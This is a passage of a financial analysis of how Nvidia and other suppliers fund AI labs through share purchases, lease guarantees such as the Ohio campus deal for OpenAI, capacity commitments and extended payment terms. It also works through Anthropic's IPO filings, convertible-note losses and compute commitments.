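These totals cover every company whose shares Nvidia buys, not just AI labs. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, a publicly traded chipmaker. It put another $2 billion into CoreWeave, a publicly traded AI cloud company, in January 2026, inews24 reports. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia's suppliers might need "assistance in terms of capital" to expand, and she called providing it a very good use of Nvidia's money.

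Meta is harder to classify because it develops its own AI models but funds them mainly from advertising. Nvidia committed to buy $3 billion of Meta shares on October 27, 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). That was two days after the quarter ended, so the purchase isn't in the $58.1 billion or the $109.7 billion. Once Nvidia has paid, the shares will count as a public holding, so anyone who looks for investments in AI developers only among the private stakes will miss them.

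Nvidia doesn't name any companies in its two notes on shareholdings, so outsiders have to compare the totals with what they know about individual deals. The results are sometimes puzzling.

In November 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia made $17.4 billion of net additions to its private stakes in fiscal 2026, but it had spent only $4.95 billion on shares of any kind by late October 2025. At least $12.5 billion of the additions must therefore have come in the next three months, the same quarter as the Anthropic agreement. This suggests that Nvidia paid Anthropic a large sum that quarter, perhaps the full $10 billion.

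The gains don't fit that explanation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, up from the $350 billion at which Google and Amazon bought shares in April. If Nvidia had paid $10 billion at the lower valuation, it should have recorded a gain of well over $10 billion in the July quarter, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued. Nvidia's gains on all its private companies that quarter were $4.9 billion. Even if all of that came from Anthropic, Nvidia's stake would have cost only about $3 billion at the $350 billion valuation. Nvidia may have paid most of the money later and at a higher price, its shares may come with terms that limit their value, or the winter's additions may have gone largely to other companies, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

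Nvidia's accounts provide a check on Kress's statement in August 2026 that the company had funded nearly $50 billion of investments in the leading labs. Fortune (2026) described the same sum more loosely, as investments that Nvidia had "publicized". From late January 2025 to July 2026, Nvidia's net additions to all its private stakes came to $48.4 billion, and it may have paid more in the month before Kress spoke. Her figure is therefore possible as a cash total, but only if the labs received almost everything Nvidia invested in private companies over that time. It is safer to treat nearly $50 billion as the top of the likely range for August, particularly when estimating how much of its $30 billion stake in OpenAI Nvidia had paid for.

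Lists of Nvidia's deals can also count the same money twice. Nvidia invested in xAI, the AI lab founded by Elon Musk. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later took over xAI, and Nvidia's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. A list that includes both the xAI investment and the SpaceX stake therefore double-counts Nvidia's original payment.

Suppose an investor pays $2 billion for shares in a lab, and a larger company then buys the lab by swapping those shares for $3 billion of its own. Someone adding up deals might count $5 billion. The investor's balance sheet would show $3 billion, and its cash-flow statement $2 billion. If the larger company's shares later trade on a stock exchange, the stake moves from the private line to the public one, again with no new payment. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much its SpaceX shares cost or whether they were among the $12.7 billion of stakes that changed lines,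 so a reader can avoid the double count but can't calculate its exact size.

The accounts put a rough upper limit on what the labs received in total, though they don't show what each one received. Adding the third quarter's $15.7 billion to the earlier $48.4 billion gives net additions of about $64 billion for the 21 months to October 25, 2026. Private AI labs can't have received much more than that from selling shares to Nvidia, unless Nvidia also sold large private stakes in that time, which would make the net additions smaller than its purchases. They probably received a good deal less, because the $64 billion also includes Nvidia's investments in every other kind of private company.

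## Guarantees, leases and payment terms: money paid only if something goes wrong

In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations on data centers that OpenAI plans to rent in Ohio. This is Nvidia's largest promise on behalf of an AI lab, and it pays only if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia's equity figures don't include the guarantee because Nvidia gets no shares for it. It has also agreed to rent computing capacity that AI clouds can't sell, signed leases that it expects other companies to take over, and given some customers longer to pay for their chips.

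### The Ohio guarantee

SB Energy, a data-center developer, is building the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. An affiliate of OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years. The landlord agreed to the leases "if and only if" Nvidia signed a guarantee, according to the contract Nvidia attached to its August 10-Q.

The campus will open in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first to open in its fiscal 2029, which runs from the end of January 2028 to late January 2029. Each phase has its own guarantee, which generally takes effect when the lease begins and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

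Nvidia's exposure may therefore never reach $105 billion. If the nine guarantees are equal, one phase opens every six months, and each guarantee shrinks evenly over 20 years, exposure would peak at about $94.5 billion when the ninth phase opens. By then, OpenAI would have paid up to four years' rent on the earlier phases. Ten years after the peak, exposure would be $42 billion.

A guarantee lasts 20 years at most. It ends sooner if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating or provides a letter of credit from a highly rated bank. Nvidia blacked out the required ratings. Nvidia is therefore likely to be released if OpenAI does well and to remain liable if OpenAI struggles, which is when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

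If OpenAI failed in 2027, before any phase had opened, Nvidia would generally owe nothing. But Nvidia blacked out an exception to the start date, as well as the formula for a payment that would apply if a lease ended before the building was ready.

### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

The contract is a "residual value guaranty". Broadly, Nvidia promises to cover certain losses if a lease fails and the property turns out to be worth less than a guaranteed minimum. The process would work like this:

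1. OpenAI's affiliate misses payments or becomes insolvent. Nvidia may make the missed payments itself to keep the lease alive, but it doesn't have to.
2. The landlord notifies Nvidia that the guarantee has been triggered. It can do this only if it has the right to end the lease and actually intends to.
3. Nvidia checks the claim, and pays some of the running costs while it does so.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, ask the landlord to find a new tenant, have the property sold, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.
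5. If the landlord still has a loss that the contract covers, Nvidia pays it.

The landlord must also pursue the tenant's parent company, which has separately guaranteed the lease, and claim on the tenant's insurance. Anything the landlord collects reduces the maximum Nvidia can owe. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

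Nvidia's choice of remedies could save it a lot of money if other companies are competing for sites with power, because it could transfer the lease to another lab and pay almost nothing. If nobody wants the site, Nvidia would have to choose between a long lease on an empty building and a large payment to the landlord.

The exact ceiling is also hard to confirm. One clause caps Nvidia's total liability under the guarantees at $105 billion, but another allows some payments on top of each guarantee's own limit, and Nvidia redacted what those payments are.

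### What Nvidia gets in return

In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. That keeps out AMD's chips and the ones OpenAI is designing. Nvidia also has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site, which adds nothing to its exposure for now.

Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment on the campus could use about 1.5 million GPUs and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. Huang's price of $40 billion per gigawatt gives a consistent figure of $170 billion for 4.25 gigawatts. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75%, one generation would bring in $113 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the full guarantee. OpenAI could replace the equipment several times over 20 years.

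Those figures may overstate how good the deal is for Nvidia. OpenAI would probably have bought many of these chips anyway, and only sales beyond those are a return on the guarantee. The guarantee also helps SB Energy finance only land, power and buildings, not chips, so OpenAI or its partners still have to find another $150 billion or more to fill the buildings.

The guarantee is still valuable to OpenAI. For example, if Nvidia's backing reduced the interest rate on $50 billion of construction debt by two percentage points, interest costs would fall by $1 billion a year, and SB Energy could pass some of that saving on as lower rent. But the saving is far smaller than the headline figure, and OpenAI gives up its choice of chips in exchange.

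### Why the accounts show a maximum instead of a debt

Unlike a borrower, Nvidia has received no money under the Ohio guarantee and may never have to pay any. US accounting rules therefore generally require a guarantor to record only the guarantee's fair value at the start, roughly what an independent company would charge to take on the same risk. If the guarantor later expects bigger losses, it records a larger liability.

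The rules also require Nvidia to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. Its smaller guarantees, which cover AI cloud companies' data-center leases, had a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion in July 2026. The cloud companies had put $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, to cover part of any loss. Nvidia mentions the escrow but doesn't subtract it, which would reduce the exposure to about $2.8 billion.

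Nvidia classifies these smaller guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else defaults. It gives no reason in its note on derivatives. Under US rules, a financial guarantee is exempt from derivative accounting only if it does no more than reimburse the beneficiary for overdue payments. Nvidia's guarantees probably don't qualify because they could also require payment in other circumstances.

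The classification affects when Nvidia reports losses. Nvidia has to revalue a credit derivative every quarter and include the change in its profit. If the AI clouds' finances got worse, Nvidia would report a loss before any of them missed a payment. In July, it described the fair values as "not significant", so it evidently thought defaults were unlikely. That is weak evidence of low risk, because Nvidia made the estimate itself.

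By October 25, Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio cap was still $105 billion, so the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in one quarter.

That month, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers even higher, at $540 billion. That equals the sum of $390 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity, $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion promised to AI clouds. Nvidia expects to spend the $390 billion on making its own products, but it may never have to pay most of the other $150 billion.

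### Estimating the expected loss

The maximum exposure says nothing about how likely a loss is. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected loss = exposure × probability of default × (1 − recovery rate)

The recovery rate is the share of the exposure that the guarantor avoids losing, for instance by finding a new tenant. Suppose a vendor has guaranteed $80 billion of a lab's leases, the lab has a 10% chance of defaulting, and the vendor would recover 60%. The expected loss is $80 billion × 10% × 40%, or $3.2 billion.

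The recovery rate depends heavily on why the lab defaulted, which this calculation ignores. If a lab fails because a competitor has better models, that competitor may want its data centers, but few companies will want them if the lab fails because customers everywhere are spending less on AI.

The next table splits the example into two cases. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI.

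| | Healthy AI market | Slump in AI demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this market | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the lab defaults | 5% | 40% |
| Recovery rate | 80% | 25% |
| Loss if the lab defaults | $16 billion | $60 billion |
| Expected loss in this market | $0.8 billion | $24 billion |

Weighting the two markets by their probabilities gives an expected loss of $5.4 billion. Nearly 90% of it comes from the slump, which has only a one-in-five chance of happening. Averaging the figures first would give a 12% chance of default, a 69% recovery rate and an expected loss of only $3.0 billion. That is too low by nearly half, because defaults and poor recoveries tend to happen together.

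The $5.4 billion is an average. The vendor would most likely lose nothing, but it would have an 8% chance of losing $60 billion, probably while its chip sales were also falling.

### Renting capacity back from AI clouds

Nvidia's take-or-pay agreements with AI clouds can cost it money even if nobody defaults. The agreements typically last six years, but the cloud can stop supplying Nvidia at any time and rent the capacity to other customers at a higher price. Nvidia's commitment falls as other customers use the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research.

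Suppose Nvidia backs $1 billion of capacity a year. If the cloud provider rents 70% of it to others, Nvidia pays $300 million for the rest and can use that capacity itself. If the provider rents out everything, Nvidia pays nothing and may receive a share of the revenue.

The deal in effect insures the cloud company against low prices. The company will sell to other customers when computing is scarce and to Nvidia when there is too much of it, so Nvidia would be buying when the market price is lowest. Nvidia warns that it might not be able to use or resell all the computing it pays for.

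These commitments totaled $36 billion in July 2026. Kress told analysts that they had fallen to $32 billion by the next quarter, Osmonbekov reports. Payments are unlikely to explain the drop, because in July Nvidia expected to pay almost nothing before fiscal 2028. The cloud providers may have rented some of the capacity to other customers, which would be a good sign for Nvidia, or the companies may have changed their agreements.

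The deals also make Nvidia's sales harder to judge. Nvidia records revenue when it sells the equipment, but the buyer may have placed the order only because Nvidia promised to rent some of it back. If Nvidia needs the computing and pays a fair price for it, it is buying a service. Otherwise, its payments are more like a delayed discount on the equipment, and the revenue it reported earlier was too high.

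### Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on

Nvidia has signed some data-center leases itself, planning to reassign them to other companies. These leases totaled $20 billion in July. They last about 15 years and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029. Nvidia's filing lists a separate $25 billion of leases that haven't started, which are for its own engineering work.

A lease of this kind binds Nvidia more directly than a guarantee does. Under the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia owes nothing unless another party defaults. Here Nvidia is the tenant and owes rent from the day the lease begins, unless another company has taken over the lease. Even then, Nvidia could still have an obligation much like a guarantee, because landlords often keep the original tenant liable after a lease is reassigned.

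The table shows when Nvidia would have to pay if no other customers used the AI clouds' capacity and nobody took over the leases.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | AI-cloud capacity ($ billion) | Leases to pass on ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 | 0 |
| 2029 | 8 | 1 |
| 2030 | 7 | 1 |
| 2031 | 6 | 1 |
| 2032 and later | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 36 | 20 |

Nvidia would owe three quarters of the AI-cloud money by January 2031, but 85% of the rent would come due later. The leases therefore expose Nvidia to data-center demand for longer, and Nvidia will learn much sooner whether the AI clouds can fill their capacity.

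### Customers with longer to pay

Nvidia's customers usually pay shortly after delivery, but Nvidia now allows 90 days to a year for some large data-center orders. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion on July 26, 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January.

Analysts measure this with days sales outstanding, the average time a company takes to collect its money. Dividing the $63.1 billion of unpaid bills by the quarter's $96.2 billion of revenue and multiplying by 91 days gives 60 days, up from 45 in the previous quarter. At the earlier pace, customers would have owed about $47.6 billion in July, so slower payments had delayed about $15.5 billion of cash.

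Nvidia's operating cash flow fell from $50.3 billion in the April quarter to $24.1 billion in the July quarter, even though revenue rose by 18%. Longer payment terms contributed to the fall, as did higher tax payments and a build-up of inventory.

The credit Nvidia extends through longer payment terms probably goes to large companies, some of which rent computing to labs, rather than directly to the labs. Nvidia says it gives these terms to investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default, and it describes AI labs as lacking investment-grade credit. In the 1990s, telecom-equipment makers took more risk by lending to much weaker customers.

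The main danger for Nvidia is its reliance on a few customers to pay. Five direct customers owed 70% of the unpaid bills, and the largest owed about $14 billion. Nvidia had already counted these sales as revenue, so if one of those customers failed to pay, Nvidia would have to record a loss.

### The $500 billion that would come from other investors

In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure "over time, subject to definitive agreements". The parties had signed only memorandums of understanding, so the plan was at the same stage as Nvidia's 2025 letter to OpenAI. Nvidia warns in its 10-Q that such preliminary arrangements may never lead to binding contracts.

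If the plan goes ahead, the financial firms would decide for themselves which projects to fund. Nvidia has committed none of the $500 billion, so that figure shouldn't be added to the $118 billion of guarantees.

Nvidia could still take on some of the risk. It says it may choose to provide "limited residual-value support" for parts of some projects, which means promising to cover some of the loss if an asset is later worth less than expected. For example, a fund might buy $10 billion of equipment, rent it out for four years and count on selling it for $3 billion afterwards. If the equipment sold for only $2 billion, Nvidia might have to cover part of the $1 billion shortfall. Investors would probably accept a lower return for that protection, but the cost to Nvidia would again be highest if demand for AI computing had fallen.

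### How limited is the risk?

Kress argues that Nvidia's investments in its partners should earn excellent returns and that "our risk is limited" (Fortune, August 2026). She called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning that others can use the equipment if one customer drops out. In November she added that Nvidia examines a customer's plans and finances closely before helping to fund its data centers.

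The Ohio contract supports her view because it caps Nvidia's exposure, lets Nvidia choose how to deal with a default, and requires no payment for a covered loss until the building is ready for use. Nvidia's guarantees, AI-cloud commitments and leases for others total at most about $170 billion, using the July figure for the leases. At the pace of early 2026, its operations would generate almost that much cash in 14 months, while many of the obligations would fall due over 15 or 20 years.

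These protections don't remove a risk that James Kisner of the equity research firm Water Tower Research described to Osmonbekov. He said Nvidia is "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes in other companies. His argument was about those stakes, but it is even stronger for the guarantees, because in a slump Nvidia could also have to pay landlords for OpenAI's data centers and rent unsold computing capacity from AI clouds.

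The guarantees could also hurt Nvidia's credit rating, because rating agencies can treat part of a guarantee as debt even if it isn't recorded as debt in the accounts. Counting all $118 billion would raise Nvidia's July debt from $33 billion to $151 billion, though that would be harsh because most of the guarantee has not taken effect.

Nvidia could easily afford the failure of a single lab in a healthy market. In a general slump, the cash flow it would need to cover the guarantees would shrink too, because it comes from selling chips to the same industry. Nvidia's current earnings are also a poor guide to its ability to pay under the Ohio guarantee, which won't start until about 2028 and could last until around 2050.

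## Checking the lab's accounts: cash received and cash sent back to suppliers

Nvidia doesn't name the labs it pays in its accounts, but a lab has to describe its financing and main contracts before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic did this in October and November 2026, and its filings include some details missing from the vendors' accounts. They confirm, for example, that Nvidia bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company listed. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts.

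When an investor pays cash for new shares in a lab, the investor's cash-flow statement should show the payment under investing activities, and the lab's should show the same amount coming in under financing activities. If only the investor records a payment, it may have bought existing shares from an employee or an earlier backer.

### What Anthropic raised and what it had left

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it three times before selling any shares. Mowshowitz read the first version as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion on hand. The first amendment supports the $131 billion figure. According to Sean, Anthropic had $95.6 billion of cash and $36.3 billion of short-term investments on September 30, a total of $131.9 billion.

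*Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue* (Blake, 2026) gives the same amount raised but only $112.4 billion in cash. That figure probably leaves out short-term investments, which Anthropic could sell quickly.

Anthropic holds $10 billion less than it has raised, and Mowshowitz concludes from this that it "has spent very little money". That is true only of its investors' money. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which its customers' payments of $17.0 billion covered. Anthropic has also had most of the investors' money for only a few months, since it raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May.

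### What the suppliers paid at the listing

Anthropic's offering raised $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). This was more than the $81.3 billion first reported because the banks running the offering used their option to buy extra shares. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers paid another $26.0 billion for shares in a private placement, a sale outside the public offering, at the same $83 a share.

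*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took the amounts for each supplier from the final prospectus. The table adds what is known about the suppliers' other payments and promises.

| Supplier | Paid at the listing | Paid earlier | Still promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion in 2026, plus older investments | $10 billion to $20 billion, with conditions |
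| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Part of its 2025 pledge | Not disclosed |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | None known | Up to $2.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Part of its 2025 pledge | Not disclosed |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | None known | Up to $42 billion of credit, never in cash |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | None known | None known |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | None known | None known |
| Amazon | None | $18.0 billion | Up to $15 billion, with conditions |

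Google has now paid about half of the $40 billion it announced in April. Its purchase at the listing used up its $10 billion option and partly met an obligation it already had, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Before the listing, Anthropic could still request up to $20 billion from Google through 2030, and Zinner reports that using the option reduces that amount by up to $10 billion. Part of the money depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded, but Google can still defer that part.

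Nvidia's payment is harder to match to a promise. Cape Fear Advisors linked it to the November 2025 agreement to invest up to $10 billion, but said this was its own inference. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic's February funding round already included "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money. If so, the $10.0 billion November purchase can't all count toward the same $10 billion limit. Nvidia's small gains on its private stakes in the July quarter suggest that it had paid Anthropic no more than about $3 billion by then, so it has probably paid between $10 billion and $13 billion in total.

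AMD gave OpenAI warrants and got no stake in return, but it is buying Anthropic's shares with cash. In July, it agreed to invest up to $5.0 billion as part of a hardware supply deal, and it has paid half.

Together, these eight companies have paid Anthropic at least $54 billion, about 21% of the roughly $259 billion it has raised, including the listing. The true share is a little higher because the $54 billion leaves out Google's older investments and whatever Nvidia and Microsoft paid in February. Most of Anthropic's capital came from investors who don't sell it chips or computing.

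### An $80 billion loss with little cash in it

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. EconoTimes reports that $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, so Anthropic didn't pay that amount in cash.

Amazon began lending Anthropic money through convertible notes in 2023. The notes still outstanding have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 per share, so they become more valuable as Anthropic's share price rises.

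Anthropic records the notes as a liability at their current value and counts any increase as a loss. Each $1 rise in the share price can add as much as $1.84 billion to its losses. On September 30 it valued the notes at $130.5 billion, 21 times their principal, and its charge for the first nine months had reached $94.3 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day. Both figures are estimates of the notes' value, so neither measures how much cash Amazon put in.

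Other shareholders bear the cost, because Amazon gets shares far below the market price and their own percentage stakes shrink. If Anthropic repaid the notes in cash instead, it would owe only the principal. It might not have to send a payment, since Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

These losses could continue because Anthropic will keep revaluing the notes until they convert. Amazon's ownership cap limits how many can convert at once, and Amazon chose not to waive it, so the notes converted into only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares at the listing. The rest will convert gradually as the cap allows. At the offering price of $83, all the notes together were worth about $22 billion more than Anthropic valued them at in September.

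The revaluation doesn't explain the remaining $8.3 billion of the half-year loss. But Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the period at positive $3.9 billion, so much of the remaining loss must have been either costs that used no cash, such as shares given to employees, or costs covered by customers paying in advance.

### $900 billion of promises to suppliers

News reports have given very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend, mostly because they use filings from different dates and only some include leases.

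| Reported by | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* | At least $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts alone, or with chip leases |
| Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* | $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for later capacity |
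| AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) | $671.5 billion | Computing contracts, without data-center leases |
| Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | Computing commitments in the October filing |
| EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) | $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases in the November 10 amendment |

Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. That is almost certainly a misreading, because Anthropic signed its largest cloud contracts, with Google and Amazon, in March and April 2026.

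The $900.9 billion is the most complete total, but even this leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more of Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. It is also about three and a half times what Anthropic has ever raised. The payments run over almost 20 years, though:

| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| 12 months from October 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $380.9 billion |
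| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion |

Adding the $117.6 billion from the listing and the placement to September's $131.9 billion gives Anthropic about $250 billion, before fees and later spending. That is three and a half times the first year's bills, but only 55% of the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030.

Customers would have to provide most of the rest. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter through 2030, it would take in another $289 billion. After paying the commitments due by then, it would have about $87 billion left, or $5.1 billion a quarter, for everything else. Its other costs in the third quarter were about $5.2 billion, judging by the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz cites. So Anthropic could roughly break even until 2031 without growing, but it would have used up its cash by then and would still owe about $449 billion. If revenue fell, it would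 run short sooner.

### How much Anthropic could cancel

Anthropic has the least freedom under its contracts with the three big cloud providers. The minimums in those contracts now total $278.5 billion, after Microsoft's rose to $47.2 billion. Anthropic can end one of the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

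Its deals with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, are much easier to cancel. Their headline value is up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity in December 2026. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the headline value.

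AIStockWire's tracker classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The tracker is a minor source, but it cites the filing for the main exit terms.

About $451 billion of the $900.9 billion, or half, is for leases that hadn't started by September 30. Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing. If a project lost its funding, Anthropic would owe less but would also lose computing capacity it was counting on.

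### What OpenAI has and hasn't disclosed

OpenAI has confidentially filed an S-1 with the SEC, according to PitchBook (2026). Investors can't read it until OpenAI publishes a version, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until then, outsiders have OpenAI's announcements, leaked figures and the contracts that Amazon, AMD and Nvidia attached to their own filings.

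Those documents show what some vendors promised OpenAI. They don't show how much cash OpenAI has, how much it spends on computing or how easily it could cancel its orders. AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion of OpenAI computing contracts and found no cancellation terms for $688 billion of them, so those terms could be strict or generous.

| Supplier | OpenAI's plan | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
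| Oracle | About $300 billion | Cancellation terms not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Cancellation terms not disclosed |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | Cancellation terms not disclosed |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Partly cancelable |
| Nvidia | About 12 gigawatts, existing and planned | Not itemized |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Binding for the first gigawatt |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | A term sheet when announced |

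In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced their plan to install 10 gigawatts of chips, which OpenAI had designed and Broadcom would help develop, between late 2026 and the end of 2029. They had signed only a term sheet for the racks of equipment, so the deal was at the same stage as Nvidia's letter of intent the month before. The sites would cost $600 billion at Huang's price of $60 billion a gigawatt, though that price assumes Nvidia's chips. Neither company gave a total, and AIStockWire's $730.4 billion doesn't include the plan.

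The rows of this table can't be added together. Oracle and Microsoft fill many of their data centers with Nvidia chips, so a gigawatt that Nvidia counts as OpenAI demand may be the same gigawatt OpenAI rents from a cloud provider.

### Following $10 billion through a lab

Suppose Nvidia pays a lab $10 billion for new shares. The lab spends 70% of it on computing, and 60% of that computing runs on Nvidia chips. The cloud companies that rent out those chips spend half of the lab's rent on Nvidia equipment, and the rest covers power, buildings, staff and profit. These percentages are illustrative.

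| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia pays the lab | $10.0 billion |
| The lab spends on computing | $7.0 billion |
| Part spent on Nvidia-based computing | $4.2 billion |
| Clouds spend on Nvidia equipment | $2.1 billion |

About a fifth of the money comes back to Nvidia in this case, possibly over several years. The result would be very different if the lab used the $10 billion to attract other money. Nvidia's 2025 letter to OpenAI, for example, would have paired each $10 billion of investment with about $40 billion of equipment sales. Someone else, such as lenders, other investors or OpenAI's customers, would have paid for at least $30 billion of those sales.

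An investment can therefore lead to many more orders than it pays for. Critics who say vendors create their own demand usually mean the $40 billion, while vendors who call the effect small usually mean the cash that returns.

Money comes back more directly to Google and Amazon, because they design chips and rent them out. But Anthropic has promised to pay them far more than they have paid Anthropic.

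| Supplier | Cash paid to Anthropic | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Cash as a share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18.0 billion | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | 16% |
| Google | At least $20.0 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | At least 16% |
| Microsoft | At least $1.0 billion | $47.2 billion by June 2033 | At least 2% |

Even if Amazon and Google paid everything they have still promised, their money would cover no more than about a third of these minimums.

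Broadcom's arrangement is the most circular. An Anthropic subsidiary will lease computing equipment from Broadcom for $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent, about a third of the total, and Rijo quotes the contract as ruling out any payment of the notes' proceeds in cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $10 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $15.6 billion in five years. Because the notes only postpone rent, the $42 billion shouldn't be counted as cash Anthropic has received.

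### What Nvidia's 20% does and doesn't measure

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, equal to 19.8% of the $293.6 billion in revenue it reported. That percentage alone does not show that Nvidia paid for a fifth of its own sales.

That would be true only if every dollar had gone to a customer that promptly spent it on Nvidia equipment. Some of the money went to companies that buy few Nvidia chips, and some may have gone to existing shareholders. Labs also spend part of what they receive on salaries and other vendors' chips, and may keep the rest for years. If a fifth of the $58.1 billion came back, as in the first example, that money would make up about 4% of revenue.

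The ratio can also understate how much Nvidia's sales depend on its support, because it leaves out the guarantees and rental promises that help customers borrow. Kress expects the labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to bring in about a quarter of its business next year, which is a better measure of dependence. But some of those labs would buy Nvidia's chips without help, so a quarter probably overstates the sales that its support creates.

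### When a sale to an investee counts as revenue

Owning shares in a customer doesn't stop a vendor from recording a sale. Under US accounting rules, the vendor needs a genuine contract, must expect to collect the money and must have handed over control of the goods. There are three main complications:

- **The vendor controls the customer.** The two companies then publish combined accounts, and sales between them disappear from revenue.
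- **The vendor has significant influence**, which accountants usually presume at 20% of the votes. It can report the sale but generally has to postpone part of the profit while the customer still holds the goods.
- **The vendor overpays for the shares.** The excess is really a discount on the goods, so the vendor subtracts it from revenue. If it paid $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion and sold the same customer $20 billion of chips, it would report $18 billion.

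The suppliers' stakes in Anthropic are too small to trigger the first two rules on size alone. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, Google 13.4% and Nvidia at least 0.9%. The shares they bought at the listing, and those Amazon holds through its notes, generally carry no votes. The third rule is hard to apply to a private lab, because there may be no market price against which to judge whether the vendor overpaid. Anthropic's listing removed that difficulty for the shares sold there, and the suppliers paid the same $83 as other buyers.

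Nvidia often sells to a cloud company that rents the chips to a lab. The cloud company is then the customer, and Nvidia's investment in the lab doesn't affect how Nvidia records the sale.

### Do vendors create their own demand?

Critics mainly argue that labs order more than they could afford without their suppliers' financing. Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it, which supports this argument. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, just over 1% of the $900.9 billion it has promised to spend. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut back with little or no notice.

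Critics also argue that vendors are "double exposed", as Kisner said of Nvidia. Amazon, an even clearer example, has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and valued its holding at $238.7 billion in September. If that value halved, Amazon would lose $119 billion on paper, more than the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The same slump could make it harder for Anthropic to pay Amazon.

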